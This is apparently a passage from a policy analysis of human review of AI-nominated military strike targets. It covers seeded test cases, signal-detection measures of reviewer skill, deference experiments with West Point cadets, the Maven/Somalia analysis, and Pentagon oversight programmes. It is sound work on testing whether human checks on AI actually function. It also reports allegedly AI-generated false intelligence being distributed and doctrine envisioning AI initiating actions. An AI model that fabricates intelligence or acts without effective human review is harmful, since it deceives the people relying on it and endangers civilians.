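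The model assumes that commanders overrule correct and mistaken rejections alike. A commander who overrules only the mistaken ones improves the review. The model also assumes that the reviewer minds a wrongful strike just as much after she has objected to it. If she feels that an overruled objection clears her of all blame, her threshold at *q* = ½ is about 63%, slightly higher than with no overruling. She then keeps rejecting, but partly to protect herself, and a commander who suspects this may take her rejections less seriously.

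### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The law of armed conflict provides a further chance to stop a strike after somebody has approved it. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one", that the target has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

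The duty to verify a target, which Wolf analyses, falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57(2)(b), which covers the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, does not specify who must do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol that this duty applies to planners and commanders, but primarily to the people who carry out the attack. When it ratified the Protocol, Britain declared that the duty applies only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but the Red Cross lists a similar duty in its 2005 study of customary law.

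In the workshop example, a pilot who sees tractors in the yard has this duty if he can break off the attack, and so does a commander who hears about the tractors in time. On the British reading, a reviewer whose rejection the commander has overruled probably does not have it, because she can't cancel the strike and can only pass on what she knows. If the strike order leaves out her reasons, the pilot may take a lorry outside the building as confirmation, without knowing that anyone had asked about the farmers.

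Under Article 57(2)(b), too, an approved attack goes ahead unless a reason to stop it becomes apparent. "Apparent" seems to demand more than the doubt that protects a person under Article 50. A pilot with serious new doubts about the building arguably may not continue, because those doubts should restore both the presumption of civilian status and the duty to verify, if there is still time to check anything. He might nevertheless read "apparent" as allowing him to continue.

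There is often no time to cancel an attack. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, and Hawley writes that an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the plane within ten seconds of his son's attempt to evade them. Article 57 did not apply to a friendly jet, because it protects civilians, but the practical problem is the same. A planned strike on the workshop might leave days between approval and attack, which is plenty of time to cancel it if whoever learns about the tractors knows whom to call.

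## How to test whether a review changes anything

A force that wants to show its review is a real check may publish how many targets its reviewers reject, but that number means little unless readers also know how many nominations were wrong. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid, and reviewers reject 10, or 1%. Even if all ten rejections are correct, 90 invalid targets pass, and they make up about 9% of approved targets, compared with 10% of nominations. If the reviewers picked the ten at random, the rejection rate would be the same, but they would probably stop one invalid target and reject nine valid ones.

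Three things determine the rejection rate *R*: the share of nominations that are invalid (*e*), the share of invalid nominations that reviewers reject (the detection rate, *D*), and the share of valid nominations that they reject by mistake (*F*).

*R* = *e* × *D* + (1 − *e*) × *F*

Someone who knows only *R* can't work out the other three. In every row of this table, reviewers reject 50 of 1,000 nominations, so the force would report a rejection rate of 5%.

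| Invalid nominations | Invalid and rejected | Valid but rejected | Invalid and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 95 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |

Changes in the rejection rate are just as hard to interpret. If rejections rise from 2% to 6% after a software update, the reviewers may have become more careful, or the new version may make worse nominations.

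A force can estimate the error rate by re-checking a random sample of approved targets, using evidence that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. Checkers who only reread the old folders will tend to repeat the old mistakes. Suppose checkers examine 300 of the 990 approved targets in the first example and find that 27, or 9%, are invalid. The true number of invalid targets among all 990 is then probably between about 60 and 125. Checkers will find no evidence either way for some targets, and they have to count those separately, because treating them as valid would make the software seem more accurate than it is.

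Counts of dead civilians are a poor test of whether a review changes anything. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official total for 2025, which leaves out anyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Such a total does not separate people who died near a valid target from people who died because the target was invalid, and it omits mistaken approvals that nobody has acted on yet.

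### Seeded test cases

Organisers of an exercise can test reviewers with seeded cases, which are nominations already known to be invalid. They mix these into the exercise queue without telling reviewers which ones they are, then count how many get rejected. Re-checking real targets is slower, and often nobody learns the truth about them.

If reviewers catch 10 of 50 seeded cases, their detection rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. The force then knows that its reviewers miss most bad nominations, but not whether they catch one in nine or one in three. If they catch 40 of 200, the interval narrows to 15% to 26%.

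The overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose ten of the 50 seeds have coordinates that don't match the address, and the other 40 are men such as the minibus driver, whose phone records fit an innocent explanation. If reviewers catch nine of the ten bad coordinates and one of the 40 men, the overall rate is still 20%, but the review is good at finding clerical errors and nearly useless at finding civilians. Organisers therefore need enough seeds of each kind to report a separate rate for each. The best source is probably old nominations that later proved wrong, with names and places changed. One seed could copy the outdated record of the Minab school.

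The exercise also has to reproduce the conditions of the real review, with the same forms, the same 60 folders a day and a commander who wants answers by evening. Reviewers who suspect a test will look harder than usual, so the measured detection rate is likely to be higher than the real one. The test covers only the mistakes its designers thought to include. The seeded cases must stay out of the live queue, because a reviewer who missed one there could send a known civilian forward for attack.

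Neither the American nor the Israeli military appears to have published results from a test like this. Some of the closest public American work comes from the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office required by federal law. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the center's staff found that military exercises everywhere lacked a realistic civilian population, and they helped write scenario events for an Army exercise in Europe to correct this. Centcom also brought a red team, a group assigned to challenge a plan, into its targeting process for one operation.

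The centre also built an AI assistant. In an exercise, it cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. The report gives no figure for how often the validated information was right. The organisers could have measured that in the same exercise by planting 50 false entries.

### Separating skill from leaning

A team that rejected everything would catch every seed, so a high detection rate doesn't prove that a review is good. The exercise also needs nominations known to be valid, so that organisers can count how many of those the team rejects. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgements made under uncertainty. It combines the two rates to measure separately how well a team can tell seeds from valid nominations and how readily it rejects nominations.

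Imagine that each folder leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Invalid targets look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and suspicion in each follows a bell curve of the same width. The reviewer rejects every folder above some cut-off. Her skill, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations:

*d*′ = *z*(share of invalid targets rejected) − *z*(share of valid targets rejected)

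Here *z* converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. Half of the curve lies below its average of 0, so *z*(50%) is 0. The other values are −0.84 for *z*(20%), −1.23 for *z*(11%) and −2.05 for *z*(2%).

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid targets rejected | 20% | 50% |
| Valid targets rejected | 2% | 11% |
| Skill (*d*′) | −0.84 − (−2.05) = 1.21 | 0 − (−1.23) = 1.23 |
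| Cut-off, above the average valid target | 2.05 standard deviations | 1.23 standard deviations |
| Rejections from 900 valid and 100 invalid nominations | 38 | 149 |

Team B rejects two and a half times as many bad targets as Team A, but it is no better at recognising them. Team A finds the same folders equally suspicious but approves them.

An auditor can convert each cut-off into a decision threshold, the lowest probability of being valid at which the team approves a target. An invalid target is about 5.8 times as likely as a valid one to look as suspicious as Team A's cut-off. But valid targets are nine times as common as invalid ones in this queue, so a target at the cut-off is still about 61% likely to be valid, and that is Team A's threshold. The same calculation puts Team B's threshold at about 81%.

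Of the 1,000 nominations, Team B rejects 30 more invalid targets than Team A, but also 81 more valid ones. It does less harm than Team A only if a wrongful strike is more than 2.7 times as bad as a missed target.

Unequal procedures should change reviewers' threshold but not their skill. If reviewers have to write a report to reject a target but only click once to approve it, the folders contain the same evidence as before and the bell curves stay where they are. But a reviewer has to be more suspicious before she thinks the report is worth writing. In the threshold model, a form with a weight of 3 lowered the reviewer's threshold from 90% to 60%, almost exactly the same as Team A's. An auditor couldn't conclude from Team A's figures alone that paperwork had caused them, since the team might sincerely believe that missed targets are nearly as bad as wrongful strikes. The auditor would have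 to remove the paperwork and see whether the team's threshold moved towards Team B's.

Some experimental evidence supports treating how well people tell friend from enemy and how readily they fire as separate. In Bryant and Smith's *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009), a Canadian defence study, people played an infantry soldier in a simulation and tried to shoot only enemies, whom they could recognise by uniform, equipment and behaviour. When the researchers made some of these cues unreliable, the players still told friend from enemy equally well, but they became much more reluctant to fire when friendly soldiers had the unreliable cues and slightly more willing when enemies did. The experiment varied the cues and not the effort each answer required, so it supports measuring the two separately more than any claim about the effect of paperwork.

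A procedure can still affect skill indirectly. Forty minutes spent on one rejection leaves less time to read the next folders. Writing may also make people think. The results of the student experiment by Tao and colleagues give a *d*′ of about 0.5 for students who only clicked and about 1.3 for those who wrote reasons for both answers. These figures are rough because they pool students who judged carefully with students who accepted everything, but most of the change is in skill. The rejection rate rose from 27% to about 37%, which could also have happened if the students had merely become more suspicious, so an auditor who looked only at that rate would have missed the change in skill.

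A convincing estimate of *d*′ needs many cases. With 50 invalid and 50 valid targets, Team A's 2% would be a single folder, and its true *d*′ could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.1. With 200 invalid and 500 valid targets, the range would be about 0.9 to 1.5.

### Experiments on deference to machine advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the best evidence so far on whether soldiers defer to machines more than other people do. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

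Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had seven or ten seconds. Most of the time they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

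In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The 95% intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, don't overlap.

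Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated, meaning that their trust in AI fits its reliability more closely than the public's does. But cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public whether the advice came from an AI or a human, so signal detection theory suggests that they may just have been more stubborn. Ruling this out would require knowing how often each group accepted correct advice that contradicted their first answers.

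The paper reports that cadets failed to switch to correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, and calls this algorithm aversion. But those percentages also appear to be calculated over all the easier AI trials, including those where the AI was wrong. If the AI was right in about half of them, participants failed to switch in roughly nine out of ten of the trials where it was right. Many had presumably given the right answer already and had nothing to change, so the percentages are probably a poor measure of distrust of AI.

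One result fits the paper's interpretation better. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The label was uninformative in this experiment because tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong. In real life, though, a reviewer should pay attention to test results.

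The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and is now mostly of historical interest. They found that reliance on AI followed something like the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident, rather than simply declining as people learned more. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. The West Point survey came three years later, after chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little for recognising aircraft, but it could well affect how people respond to something called an AI.

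The cadets also volunteered, and they were students with no experience of reviewing targets. They scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and guessing would give about 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they can't show that military training caused it.

Neither study tested unequal procedures for approving and rejecting. Keeping an answer and changing it took about the same effort, and nobody had to write reasons. Participants also made up their own minds before they saw the advice, while a target reviewer first sees the building as a nomination with a score of 0.87.

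A direct test would use one seeded queue and two versions of the form. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would have to justify only rejections, and the other half would do equal work to approve or reject. If the one-sided form cut detection from 50% to 20%, about 40 seeded cases in each group would usually be enough to show it. Showing a drop from 35% to 20% would take about 135 in each group. Both numbers should be larger in practice, because answers from the same reviewer tend to resemble each other. An army that already runs targeting exercises could run this test at little extra expense.

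### The analysis of strikes in Somalia

Laboratory results do not show what happens when armies use such software in a war. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. By his account, the software's algorithms were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and it reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. He found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

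The Intercept published the same analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is about timing and shouldn't be read as a claim about cause. The number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't.

At about the same time, in 2017, the Trump administration adopted rules for counterterrorism strikes that were reportedly looser than Obama's, and that alone could have led to more deaths. The number of strikes matters too. Suppose a force carries out 20 strikes before it gets new software and 10% of them kill civilians, then carries out 60 afterwards and 7% do. Strikes that kill civilians have doubled, from two to about four, even though a smaller share of strikes kill civilians. It is also unclear how much the software contributed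 at first, since special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected the earliest algorithms.

The analysis is stronger as a challenge to claims that AI made targeting more precise. People who make such claims need evidence for them, and they at least have to explain the rise in civilian harm. But that rise has many possible causes, so it can't show that Maven made matters worse or rule out that harm would have risen even more without it.

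Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the public doesn't know how anyone judged, before the attack, whether its occupants were lawful targets.

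### The records an auditor needs

With the right records, the military could answer much of this itself. An auditor would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Every nomination, including rejected and unanswered ones, with its score and the software version and cut-off | The rejection rate for machine nominations, and whether the software changed |
| When the reviewer opened the folder, what she looked at and when she answered | Whether she had time to read the evidence |
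| The form as she saw it, with any preselected answer and the fields each answer required | How much more work rejecting took |
| Her answer and reasons, and who overruled her and why | Whether rejections had any effect |
| A permanent identifier for each person or place | How often rejected targets came back |
| The date of each piece of evidence, and any warnings on the screen | Whether she could have known that a record was old |
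| What later evidence showed, with "unknown" as a permitted entry | The error rate |

The hardest record to keep is whether rejected targets were valid. Analysts assess the result after a strike, but nobody routinely checks a building that a reviewer took off the list. A force will therefore know more about its wrongful strikes than about the valid targets it rejected, unless it also follows up a random sample of rejections.

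Reviewers also adapt to what auditors measure. If a supervisor criticises anyone who answers in less than two minutes, people will leave folders open while they do something else. Review times are therefore most useful for identifying folders that can't have been read carefully, such as one that was open for only 20 seconds. A folder that was open for an hour may not have been read carefully either.

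### The inspector general's review of May 2026

The Pentagon has been losing staff and systems that might have done some of this work. In 2022 it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, including reducing target misidentification and cognitive bias and building a common database of civilian harm. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the plan on 13 May.

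It judged seven of the objectives mostly complete and four partly complete in February 2025. That month, the Army secretary and the acting policy chief proposed large cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department had already acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, many of the specialist staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for the database. By the end of September 2025, none of the 11 objectives was complete. According to the Department of War's own report, the civilian protection centre had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by that September. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, relaying The Intercept's reporting, adds that only one civilian-harm specialist remained at Centcom, and that the centre's remaining staff said they weren't allowed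 to investigate incidents such as the Minab strike.

Some of the trouble began before the cuts. The watchdog also blamed slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. User tests had shown that the database was unusable before the Army stopped the project, though more money might have fixed it.

The loss still matters for anyone trying to measure errors, because the database could have helped corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) noted that the evaluation became public on the same day that the US commander overseeing the war in Iran said his forces had no means to corroborate such reports.

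A less noticed finding is that the Joint Staff had not set a minimum level of confidence in the intelligence for positive identification. It had added common terms for levels of confidence to its doctrine, but doctrine is only advice. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never asked it to set a minimum. If commands use different levels, an auditor can't compare their rejection or error rates, because the same folder could pass at one headquarters and fail at another. The watchdog covered the problem in more detail in February 2026, in *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, but the final report is classified.

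Pentagon leaders dispute much of this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying with the law because the centre still had full-time staff, and that he saw no need for a new compliance plan. At a hearing two days after publication, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll blamed some of the disruption on reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the senior commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 said they wanted to keep the programme, and that by August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it.

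The centre's former head of harm assessments called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage, and Just Security reported concerns about the office's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. The evaluators did record that policy officials had refused to let them watch a steering committee meeting or open the tool that tracked the plan's progress. They ended their work in September 2025, five months before the war with Iran.

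The evaluation measured whether the department had carried out a plan, not whether reviewers catch bad targets. In 2021 the watchdog had found that Centcom followed its procedures for choosing and striking targets, but that finding doesn't show what share of bad targets reviewers caught. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set measures of whether the plan was having any effect, and the Pentagon disagreed. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command selects and strikes targets. If that evaluation only checks whether each file has the right signatures, it will probably miss the mistakes that a seeded queue could reveal.

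## Ways to remove the lean towards striking, and their costs

A force whose reviewers miss bad nominations can change the form they fill in, the order in which they see the evidence, or what happens when they don't answer. The Pentagon already uses rules of this kind elsewhere, to get more approvals. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum meant to get counter-drone equipment into use faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If nobody answers within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The department's press release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, mentions a written rationale only for denials. Hegseth reissued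 the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the details may have changed.

The memo doesn't change the rules for operational use, so it doesn't show how anyone approves targets. But it does show a department that wants more approvals requiring paperwork for refusals. That may be reasonable for a radar or a jammer, since officials can withdraw an interim approval if the equipment causes trouble, but they can't undo a strike.

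The same department chose the opposite rule for software written by AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in effect from 8 September, that requires programmers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Under a similar rule for targeting, reviewers would treat the brick workshop's 0.87 as unverified until somebody had checked it.

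### Changing the form

The simplest change is to ask the reviewer for a short written reason whether she approves or rejects the target. If both answers take equal effort, that effort no longer shifts her decision threshold. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment were better at judging suggestions when they had to write reasons, but their reasons were very short. A targeting reviewer who wrote for five minutes on each of 60 folders would spend half of a ten-hour shift writing, so a force would have to hire more reviewers, send them fewer folders or accept brief reasons.

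Brief reasons can still be useful if the form has one box for the best innocent explanation of the evidence and another for whatever rules that explanation out. In the minibus driver's case, the reviewer would write in the first box that passengers phone drivers, and then find that she had nothing to put in the second.

When this rule fails, it is usually because reviewers give stock phrases as reasons. A supervisor can test for this easily by shuffling ten reasons and the ten folders they came from, then asking a colleague to match them. Guessing would get one right on average. If the colleague does little better than that, the reasons contain almost no information about the individual targets.

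Asking for reasons only on approval fits the law's presumption of civilian status better, and it resembles the prompt in the antibiotic trial, which made doctors justify a prescription. But it can easily make reviewers too reluctant to approve. In the threshold model, a small burden on approving raised the reviewer's threshold from 90% to 95%. In the earlier group of 100 flagged men, a check found evidence of fighting against 30, of whom 28 were fighters, so each of the 30 was about 93% likely to be a valid target. The reviewer would approve all 30 at the 90% threshold, but raising it to 95% makes her reject them all, which spares two men who are not fighters and misses 28 who are. If a missed target counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful strike as nine, the higher threshold increases the harm from 18 units to 28.

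A third option is to make rejection quick, with a click and a reason code. The list of codes must include "evidence insufficient", or reviewers will face the same problem as Polish applicants whose circumstances matched none of the listed options. It also needs a blank field for objections nobody foresaw. The drawback is that a code gives the nominating cell little information about what to fix, and gives a commander little to weigh.

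A force could recover most of that information by requiring a full explanation for one rejection in ten, chosen at random after the reviewer clicks to reject. Suppose, as before, that a desk has 1,440 minutes a day for 500 nominations, that an approval takes 2 minutes and that a rejection with a full written explanation takes 30. If every rejection needs a full explanation, the desk can reject 15 nominations a day. If only one in ten does and the others take 2 minutes each, the average rejection takes 4.8 minutes and the desk can reject 157. The reviewer's expected burden from explaining a rejection falls to a tenth, which in the threshold model raises her threshold for approving from 60% back up to 87%.

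Sampling approvals in the same way would be fairer and would close the remaining gap. But each answer would then take 4.8 minutes on average, so a desk could clear only 300 nominations a day. A force processing 5,000 a day would need 17 desks instead of ten.

### Changing the order and the evidence

A reviewer who sees the software's score first, say 0.87, starts from that number and needs reasons to go lower. The form could instead show her the evidence and record her own estimate before revealing the score. She could then revise her estimate, and the log would keep both versions. Comparing them over a few hundred folders would show how often reviewers move towards the software's score and, where the truth later comes out, whether moving made their estimates more accurate.

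There is little evidence that this order helps. In the West Point survey by Kahn and colleagues, participants gave their own answer before any advice arrived, and some still switched to a wrong one. No group saw the advice first, so the survey can't show how many more would have switched. The reviewer also knows that the software flagged the workshop, because it is in the queue, and the software may have chosen what is in the folder. Mixing in places that the software did not flag would hide the flag, but this would be safe only in an exercise, for the same reason that seeded cases have to stay out of the live queue. Some reviewers will also stick to a first answer because they have written it down, even when the software is right.

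Requiring two confirmations would do more to reduce the lean towards striking, if the two are really independent. Israel's pre-war target bank required two sources. In a somewhat similar civilian rule, the US Department of Homeland Security forbids its officers to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches and seizures, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

Suppose software flags 1,000 men, 480 of them fighters, and that any one confirmation passes 80% of the fighters and 10% of the others.

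| Rule | Fighters approved | Others approved | Share who are fighters | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmation | 384 | 52 | 88% | 96 |
| Two, independent | 307 | 5 | 98% | 173 |
| Two that trace back to the same source | 384 | 52 | 88% | 96 |

The second independent check spares 47 men but misses 77 more fighters, so it is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed target. The case in the last row is dangerous because its file would show two confirmations and look as strong as the file in the row above.

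AI makes it easier to mistake two items from one origin for independent confirmation. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators asked for an investigation into an interdiction (an operation to stop and search or seize something) that US forces called off. Special Operations Command Pacific had allegedly distributed intelligence containing false information generated by AI, though nobody has established this publicly. If this can happen, a reviewer who confirms a machine's nomination with an intelligence report may be confirming it with another machine's output. Reviewers would have to trace each confirmation back to the original intercept, image or witness, and count two items from one origin as one.

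The rule also tends to be relaxed when commanders are impatient. Israel reportedly loosened its version when the war in Gaza began. At Homeland Security, the chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the AI policy, including its bans on certain uses, but must document the reasons. Some power to waive requirements is probably unavoidable, and documentation at least lets auditors count the waivers.

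### When time runs out

If unanswered nominations lapse, an overloaded reviewer misses targets instead of letting through strikes nobody has examined. Suppose she can read only 40 of the 60 nominations she receives each day. At the earlier rate of 48% valid, she misses about ten real targets a day. If the unread nominations return to the queue instead, the backlog grows by 20 a day. A commander would be right to find this intolerable.

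One answer is to send the reviewer fewer folders, since on Wolf's reading the duty to verify also covers how a force sets up its software. A force that can read 40 folders could set the software to nominate only its 40 strongest cases. The other 20 would still be missed, but they would be the weakest cases rather than whichever ones were at the bottom of the pile.

The counter-drone memo suggests another option, which is to send any folder nobody has opened by the deadline to a named senior officer. No strike follows until that officer decides. This works for a handful of folders but fails if 20 arrive every evening.

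If unanswered nominations lapse, a reviewer can also reject a target without saying so. She may doubt that a building is the workshop it is said to be, but leave the nomination unanswered to avoid an argument. The log should therefore count lapsed nominations separately from rejections. A reviewer whose nominations often lapse may have too much work or be afraid of her commander.

### The case against slower approval

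Each of these changes slows the review or means fewer targets are struck, and officers have good reasons to mind. Delay matters more for a mobile launcher than for a rocket workshop, which stays where it is. Suppose a launcher stays in one spot for 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there is 72% after a ten-minute review and 26% after a 40-minute review. If it gets away, its next rockets may kill the reviewer's own colleagues, or civilians on her side.

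John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster has the advantage. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, as saying that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed of this loop. The Pentagon's unreleased targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further, stating in a passage quoted by NDTV that the pace of war and adversaries' own progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

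If an enemy really will attack in the next hour, waiting can do serious harm, and the reviewer should include it in *M*, the harm from missing a target. If missing the launcher is as bad as a wrongful strike, her threshold is 50%, and she can defend that figure openly. Making rejection tedious also lowers the threshold, but it does so for every target in the queue, including the tractor shed, without anyone having to justify the change.

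For planned strikes, much of the checking that causes delay can also be done before time is short. The record on the school at Minab had been wrong for about ten years. In any of those years, someone could have spent ten minutes checking a recent image without slowing the first day of the war.

Gary Corn (not the Geoffrey Corn who wrote about the presumption about enemy forces) used to help advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on legal matters. He told Lyngaas that the question is how fast a force chooses to "run with scissors", or whether it can safely avoid doing so. He thinks the Pentagon is currently sprinting, but he implies that holding back has disadvantages too.

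Another objection is that a sceptical reviewer may reject good advice. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites a philosophical defence of deferring to decision-support software under certain conditions, and warns that criticism of one system may not apply to another. The objection is reasonable when the software is very accurate. Suppose 980 of 1,000 nominations are valid. Reviewers who catch half of the 20 bad ones and wrongly reject 5% of the good ones prevent ten wrongful strikes and miss 49 targets. If a wrongful strike counts as nine times as harmful as a missed target, they prevent 90 units of harm and cause 49. If they wrongly reject 10% of the good ones, they cause 98 units, and the force would do better without the reviewers.

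A force with excellent software should worry about careless scepticism. But it has to show that the software is excellent on the people it is searching, and no force has published figures that show this. Wood and colleagues also list the opposite problem, that decision-support systems may feed automation bias and action bias, which is a preference for acting over waiting. Both could lead a reviewer to approve a recommended strike.

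Training reviewers to resist these biases will help only so far. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that eliminating automation bias was a "pipe dream" because researchers don't know how to do it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. She was not a neutral witness, but if she is even roughly right, a procedure has to work even when reviewers are biased.

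Reviewers can also fairly complain that giving more written reasons makes them easier to blame. The EU data protection supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure the way the front of a car absorbs a crash. A log that includes the reviewer's two sentences but omits the quota her commander set would put her in that position. The force can reduce the problem by recording the quota, the deadline and any decision to overrule her alongside her answer.

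### Planned strikes and self-defence

A Patriot crew with a ballistic missile a minute away can't collect two confirmations, so a default in favour of firing may be right. A force can still confine that default to missiles, and to hours and places where it expects an attack.

The same reasoning applies to a drone diving at a base, so Hegseth's insistence on treating delay as a risk makes sense for counter-drone equipment. The reasoning does not apply to a man whose phone records look suspicious, because he will probably be in the same town tomorrow, and if the software is wrong about him, the force loses nothing by waiting.

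Between these cases, a command can call a planned strike urgent to get it through the shorter review. To test for this, the officer who invokes the urgent procedure could write one line on whether the target would still be there, and the harm still preventable, after the time a normal review takes. If the urgent share then rises from 10% of strikes to 60% while the war stays the same, somebody is probably using the urgent procedure to avoid the normal review.

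### What the rules now require

Most existing rules settle that a human decides and leave open how the human's approval or rejection gets into the record.

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last revised in January 2023. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields certain autonomous weapons. It is doubtful whether software that only proposes a target to a human counts as a weapon under the directive. The directive also doesn't specify what a reviewer must write to approve or reject a nomination.

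In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have been publicly announced by early November. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable, but the published wording on the update doesn't mention how reviewers should record their answers.

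The April 2026 targeting doctrine may matter more to a reviewer at a desk. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", replacing today's systems, in which a human initiates them. That is close to management by exception, where an action proceeds unless someone objects. The chapter acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes current systems, so it need not contradict a chapter about future ones.

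The department's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "'AI-first' warfighting force". The three senators complain that it treats governance requirements as obstacles. A 2021 memo lists six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, but KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) explains that these aren't binding. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system in use. Monitoring could include rejection rates, but nothing in the account suggests that it does.

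The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both requirements concern oversight of weapons programmes, not decisions about individual targets. For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That proposal concerns organisation and budgets.

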